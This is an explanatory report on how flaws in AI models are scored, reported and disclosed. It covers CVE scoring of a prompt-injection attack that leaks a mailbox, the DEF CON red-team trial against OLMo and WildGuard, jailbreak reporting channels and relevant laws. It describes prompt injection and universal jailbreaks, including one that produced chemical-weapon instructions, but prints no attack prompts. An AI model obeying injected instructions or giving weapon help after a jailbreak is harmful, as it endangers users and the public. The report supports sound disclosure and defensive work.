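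Even an application-level entry can be hard to score. A CVSS version 3.1 score depends partly on whether the attack needs a user to do something, whether it relies on conditions outside the attacker's control, and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. For Larchmere Mail, a scorer could reasonably judge each of these either way. The customer asked for a summary, but people do that every day. The model might follow the hidden instruction only some of the time. The assistant leaked the mailbox, which may or may not count as a separate component.

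Even if all scorers agree that the attack comes over the network, needs no account, and does high damage to confidentiality and none to integrity or availability, their answers to the other three questions can move the score from 5.3, which is medium, to 8.6, near the top of the high range. CVSS 3.1 also has no question about how often an attack works, so an injection that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may get the same score as one that always succeeds.

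Spring and colleagues instead favoured letting each organisation decide how urgently to act, based on its own circumstances. CISA now adds a few such judgements to CVE records. For the GitLab flaw, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that the attack could not be automated, and that the technical impact was total. A security team can use these judgements without deciding whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction.

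Hosted models create a separate problem, because companies can change them without telling anyone. A customer who reads that Larchmere Scan 4.2 is vulnerable can check her version, but someone who uses a chatbot through a website often can't tell which model answered her yesterday. Štorek and colleagues ran into this problem when their attack on GitHub Copilot stopped working and they could not determine why. The 2024 rules let a record identify an affected product by date as well as by version, and the Proofpoint record does so. Dates help if the vendor discloses when it made the fix, but they help less if it runs several versions of a model at the same time or if a later update brings the weakness back.

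Copies of downloadable models are hard to track. People train a published model further on their own data, compress it to fit on a laptop or combine it with another model, and then publish the result, which may or may not keep the original weakness. Under the 2024 rules, products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, and other products should get separate ones. It isn't clear how this applies to a model whose weights have all changed slightly during further training. If 50 derived models might have the flaw, someone would need to test all 50 to learn which belong in the record.

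A fix would not spread easily either. The original publisher can release better weights, but each downstream developer would have to repeat their further training on those weights and publish again. Spring and colleagues saw a similar problem with one of their two T-shirt models, which other people had rebuilt in several programming frameworks. Derived language models are far more common now than derived image detectors were then, so the tracking problem has presumably got worse.

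### How many AI flaws already have numbers?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to count the CVE records related to AI. He built a system of language model agents, in which one proposes a classification and another criticises it, and ran it on about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or an adversarial attack on AI. It then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's classification of attacks.

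| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Records with an adversarial element became more common from 2024. Some of NIST's categories hardly appeared, and Maugeri calls for more research and more detailed reports on them.

The adversarial figure is sensitive to small errors because nearly all the records are unrelated to AI. If the system wrongly labelled one in 200 of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would produce about 630 false cases, almost as many as the whole adversarial group. Many CVE descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so they give a classifier little information. Maugeri recommends using the full advisories and more advanced models in future.

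Two thirds of the AI-related records describe ordinary software flaws. Citing this as support for the working group's view that most issues arise outside the model is partly circular, because if CNAs refuse to number weaknesses in models, those weaknesses will not appear in the catalogue however common they are. The study is better evidence of which flaws people report and number than of where flaws occur.

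### The programme's load in 2026

The CVE Program has had to consider these questions while dealing with a large amount of other work. The flaws that language models now find in ordinary software fit the CVE system well, but they take up the time of the people who would also have to decide how to handle weaknesses in the models themselves.

The number of new CVEs was rising before the strongest of these models appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported in April that there had been 18,247 so far that year, 27.9 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. At that rate of 174 a day, the full-year total would be about 63,500. In February an international forum of incident response teams had forecast 50,000. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who tracks the figures, expected 70,135, compared with 48,171 in 2025.

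By August 2026, GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers that year, and CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that many inaccurate AI-generated reports had arrived in the first four months of the year. Most later reports were valid, but the invalid ones had become more convincing and took longer to reject.

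The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI-found flaws in July, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a survey, some attendees said they were getting at least ten times as many reports as before. Respondents mostly described the bottleneck as triage, the work of checking whether a report is real, new and important. AI helped them draft records and reproduce flaws, but usually not enough to offset the extra volume. The respondents had chosen to attend an event on this subject, and the organisers treated the survey as a trial run.

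A speaker from NVIDIA said that AI-assisted reports often exaggerated severity. Models did better when they answered the individual CVSS questions than when they produced a score directly. This method is less useful for prompt injection, because those questions are hard to answer there.

People who know the programme well disagree about how serious the situation is. Gamblin told the forum that the CVE Program exists to give flaws names, and that a longer list partly reflects better reporting. Only a small fraction of published flaws need urgent action. Katie Noble, a board member who leads Intel's response to product flaws, doubted that the programme could keep up. Both could be right, because even a flaw that nobody exploits takes time to check and number.

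The US government has started to adjust the system. In April, as Sivesind (2026) describes in *The NVD Course Correction*, NIST announced a major change to how it runs the National Vulnerability Database. In August it asked for ideas on modernising the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* with four proposals for rebuilding the whole CVE system. Starks reports that CISA's September plan for better records was criticised for not addressing how to identify software products consistently. If the CVE programme still struggles to identify ordinary products, it will have even more trouble identifying the many copies of a language model.

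The programme is also testing whether AI companies can take on some of the work. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets participating companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software. They must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, warn the supplier before publishing and propose a fix where feasible. They may not assign an identifier to a flaw in a product whose supplier is itself a CNA. For other suppliers' products, they can assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The pilot lasts six months and ends with a formal review.

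OpenAI and Anthropic had both received temporary status by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This status is separate from their authority to assign identifiers for their own products. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic obtained that authority on 28 July. The pilot may help clear the queue of ordinary flaws, but it does not change which weaknesses in models qualify for a CVE identifier. OpenAI can now assign identifiers to bugs that its models find in other people's code, but its policy still excludes jailbreaks of those models.

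## What would a disclosure process built for AI models look like?

The CVE system has no obvious place for most jailbreaks, and it suits failures that involve no attacker even less. For example, the AI Incident Database describes two cases in which lawyers filed court documents citing legal cases that a chatbot had made up, which harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. Several groups have designed ways to report such failures, or to report jailbreaks more reliably, and have tried out parts of their designs.

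### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

The most detailed design comes from Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Their process adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure to accept reports of any flaw, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. An image generator that shows nearly all doctors as men could have such a flaw, even though no attacker gains anything from it.

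One wrong answer is usually not a flaw, because people expect models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use, and even a report of thousands may only lead the vendor to update its training data. A report that describes an easy way to get any message past the filter is much more valuable. Cattell and colleagues accept that some errors are so serious that even one is unacceptable, and would judge those case by case.

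This definition works only if the vendor has said what the model is for. Developers often publish a model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits. Under the proposal, the card would state the system's intent, with measurable claims where possible. The maker of a malware detector might promise a false positive rate of 0.001 for every customer with more than 100 computers. The card would also state the scope, mainly by listing known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year. It would have to describe the whole system, because a filter in the finished product may block hate speech that the language model produces.

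Judging flaws against the model card lets vendors hold different models to different standards. It would make little sense, for example, to fault a model for answering harmful requests if it was released without safeguards for other developers to build on. But this approach also gives vendors a reason to promise as little as possible, since nobody can report a flaw against a card that claims nothing. Cattell and colleagues found the card for one model from the French company Mistral too sparse for their process.

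A "common use" clause is supposed to limit this problem. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its model card does not mention, the vendor has to add that use to the card, and people can then report flaws in that use. The paper suggests a threshold such as a percentage of users but doesn't give a number. With a hosted model, usually only the vendor knows how many people use it for a given purpose, so the vendor would have to supply the evidence for widening its own responsibilities.

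The vendor first checks whether the sample inputs and outputs support the report, then whether the behaviour violates the model card. The researcher can appeal the decision to an independent panel. In ordinary software security, she could publish a demonstration for others to repeat. That works less well for a claim about how often a hosted model fails, because the vendor may hold the only data that could settle it. The panel could examine that data in confidence.

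Finally, researchers would submit their examples in a standard format so that the vendor could rerun them automatically. The vendor would keep the examples from accepted reports and test later versions of the model on them, which could catch a weakness that returns after a silent update. Cattell and colleagues also want vendors to train models on reported examples, which would weaken this check just as training on known jailbreaks weakens a fixed benchmark.

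### How many failures make a flaw?

Suppose Larchmere, the fictional software company, sells an assistant that answers questions about a customer's documents. Larchmere claims in the model card that at most 1 per cent of answers cite a document that doesn't exist. Before seeing any answers, a researcher writes 200 varied questions of the kind that office staff ask. She then puts each one to the assistant in a new conversation. Twelve of the answers, or 6 per cent, cite documents that don't exist.

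She may just have been unlucky, so she works out which failure rates are reasonably compatible with her result. One standard method is the Wilson interval. For a failure rate p observed in n independent trials, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, this gives (0.0696 ± 0.0343) ÷ 1.0192, or about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. The whole interval is above 1 per cent, so the claim fails on this test set. If the true rate were 1 per cent, she would have expected two failures, and the chance of seeing 12 or more would have been about one in a million.

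The trials have to be independent. Two hundred rewordings of one question might all fail for the same reason, and she would learn little from them about other questions. Larchmere could also reply that its customers ask different things, so a good model card would state which kinds of question the 1 per cent covers.

The calculation is invalid if she saw the answers before choosing which questions to report. Suppose the assistant fails 1 per cent of the time. She asks 1,200 questions, gets the expected 12 failures, and leaves out 1,000 of the good answers. Her report again shows 12 failures in 200, and no reader could tell it from the honest one.

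An honest researcher can make the same mistake. Suppose she asks 25 questions on each of 40 subjects and notices two failures on travel expenses. Taken alone, two failures in 25 give an interval that starts at 2.2 per cent, which seems to refute the claim. But if the true rate is 1 per cent on every subject, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the 40 will show two or more failures. She should treat travel expenses as a lead, write new questions about them, and base her report on the second test.

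### The trial at DEF CON

Cattell wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper did not discuss the drawbacks of the process, mostly because the process was untested. It was first tried in August 2024 at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened.

Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had combined it with WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and answers, and had written a model card with deliberately unachievable claims. Staff from the Allen Institute and its partner on OLMo's safety, the UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor. They judged whether each report was important, had good evidence and showed a violation of the card. Over two days, 495 people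 submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*. Many of the hackers were used to a standard under which one working exploit proves that a program has a security hole, so they sent in single prompts that had got past the safeguards. The judges returned most reports at the first check, usually because the reports demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic.

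After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 award for a single valid prompt, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. The small award kept people interested but drew so many jailbreaks that by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying it for them. One security engineer was frustrated by the demand for more evidence and then by the loss of the $50 awards, but he went on to demonstrate more systematic failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend that vendors offer small awards but limit them.

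The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not report the model's failures and hide its successes. This protects against the trick with the 1,200 questions only if all testing takes place on the recorded system. Anyone can download OLMo, so a participant could have searched for bad prompts on her own computer first.

Another participant noticed that the card could be read as supporting using OLMo for legal advice. He showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the judges changed the card to exclude this use. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, because few people read a model card before asking a chatbot a question. Excluding a popular use is also the opposite of what the common use clause was meant to achieve,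 which was to make the vendor take responsibility for such uses.

While reading the reports, the judges discovered a problem with their own set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the answer, and this made jailbreaks easier. The participants did not know this, so many of their reports about OLMo were partly about how the organisers had connected the two models. This supports the proposal that cards should describe whole systems.

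The trial revealed much less about the independent panel. Cattell and colleagues had planned one for the event, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state in *FLARE-AI* that it settled disputes. But McGregor and colleagues describe only volunteers who helped participants argue their cases, and report no rulings by independent judges. The people who decided whether OLMo had violated its card worked on OLMo's safety. They also had little to lose by admitting a flaw, since they had written the card intending it to be violated. A company with sales at stake might be less willing to admit one.

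### Who should receive a jailbreak report?

Other proposals deal mainly with jailbreaks. In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre. The proposal applies the centre's existing advice on software flaws to "safeguard bypasses" and suggests that developers run programmes for reporting them, with or without a bounty.

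Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles. A programme should have a clear scope, and reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique number for each. Developers should deal with the weaknesses they already know about before inviting outsiders to look for more. According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the two agencies warn that a company without mature security and disclosure processes may mishandle reports. The warning is probably right, but it gives a badly run company an excuse to put off accepting reports.

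The UK agencies left open the difficult questions of how to reward researchers, how public a programme should be, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. They also asked how companies could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another.

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave tried to answer most of these questions in an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. Both have found and reported jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Even with his contacts, he finds that companies dispute the severity of the problems he reports and set their own timetables for fixing them.

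They want companies to make some changes immediately. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected vendors. Companies would accept reports all year, share data on jailbreaks with each other, and publish the criteria by which they grade severity. An independent expert would ideally hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and it would appear in published statistics.

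For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade each report and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay a bounty from the companies' contributions. This would make it harder for one company to bury a report, but a company that disliked the clearinghouse's grades might threaten to stop contributing.

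FLARE-AI is a simpler tool that sends one report to whichever developers, agencies and databases the researcher selects. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The existing forms had seven to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most identified the model only by name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the researcher reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required.

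| Proposal | Who receives reports | How other vendors learn of them | When publication follows | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | The vendor, with appeals to a panel | Through a public record of flaws | No fixed period | Not settled |
| UK programmes | The model's developer | Left open | Left open | The developer, if it offers a bounty |
| Clearinghouse | An independent body | The clearinghouse tells them all at once | After a limited embargo | Participating companies |
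| FLARE-AI | Recipients the researcher chooses | She can send them the same report | No set date | No bounty |

The clearinghouse is still only a proposal, but companies have tried some of the smaller changes. After the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Researchers can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other vendors, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar channel for chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic's terms are much stricter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use this agreement.

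The Forum has also begun work on a common measure of severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum has proposed a scale similar to CVSS, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The scale could answer one of the UK agencies' questions, although a scale from an industry body doesn't remove the conflict of interest when a company grades its own product.

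FLARE-AI has a working demonstration, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped improve it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Researchers can also adopt their own disclosure rules without waiting for vendors. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but treats most bad behaviour by models as a separate category. The distinction depends partly on whether a specific fix exists. Universal jailbreaks don't fit that criterion well, because blocking one rarely fixes the underlying weakness.

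### Public records and legal duties

Several public databases already collect AI failures, including the AI Incident Database. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts reports of weaknesses from the public and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. MITRE, a US non-profit that helps run the CVE system, also runs ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems and the techniques used in them.

These databases are useful for seeing what kinds of failures occur, but they do not work like the CVE catalogue. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues objected that the Incident and Vulnerability Databases did not coordinate disclosure with vendors or give them a way to reply. Longpre and colleagues still found no such coordination at either database in their 2026 comparison. Someone who reads a news story about a chatbot also may not learn whether the version she uses has the same flaw.

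EU and US law mostly requires companies to report serious harm, and deals less with flaws that researchers find before anyone is hurt. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to ordinary disclosure because it requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Since September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

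US states have created some of the clearest reporting duties. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours. A jailbreak that a researcher discloses before anyone misuses it would usually not count as such an incident, so the company could still ignore the disclosure.

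*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that ten state bills on advanced AI regulate developers but offer no safe harbour to people who use AI in security research. A Michigan bill, for example, would require developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. A cautious developer might respond by restricting requests that look like hacking, including those from people who have permission to test the target system.

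### The cost of judging reports and the risk of publishing them

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each flaw report to a small peer review. The judges at DEF CON sometimes needed to know about law or chemistry, and luckily had experts to ask. They also had to decide what counted as harmful when the answer depended on the user's purpose or culture. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a vendor that cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. A small company might then have to prohibit many uses, including some that people value.

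The event took place before language models had filled bug bounties with plausible false reports, so a public programme today could have far more reports to review. Asking for statistical evidence would remove many weak reports, but would also shift some of the cost to researchers. Running 200 long tasks with an agent could be expensive, even though asking a chatbot 200 questions may cost very little. Owiredu-Ashley had to abandon most of his planned conversations because he couldn't afford them. Vendors could reduce this cost by giving researchers free access to the models they test.

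McGregor and colleagues also recommend screening people by their record of successful reports. This would save the judges time, but it might have kept out the security engineer, who began with single jailbreaks and went on to win the event's award for the best body of work.

Vendors may have a legal reason to avoid keeping good records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a company's notes about its model's risks could help someone prove the company negligent. The automated process proposed by Cattell and colleagues would create this kind of evidence, because the vendor would store every accepted flaw and keep testing for it. A company might therefore prefer not to accept reports unless the law required it to.

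A public list of flaws helps users and companies that build on a model, but it also helps attackers. McGregor and colleagues regard what to disclose and when as open questions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target, and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports. But if a researcher sends a working jailbreak to a dozen recipients, someone could still leak or steal any of those copies.

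A safer public record could name the affected versions, the kind of failure and how often it occurred, but leave out the prompts. Users could then avoid a bad version, and other vendors could ask for the details privately. An independent body would need access to the private material to check the result, as with the attacks that Guo and colleagues withheld.
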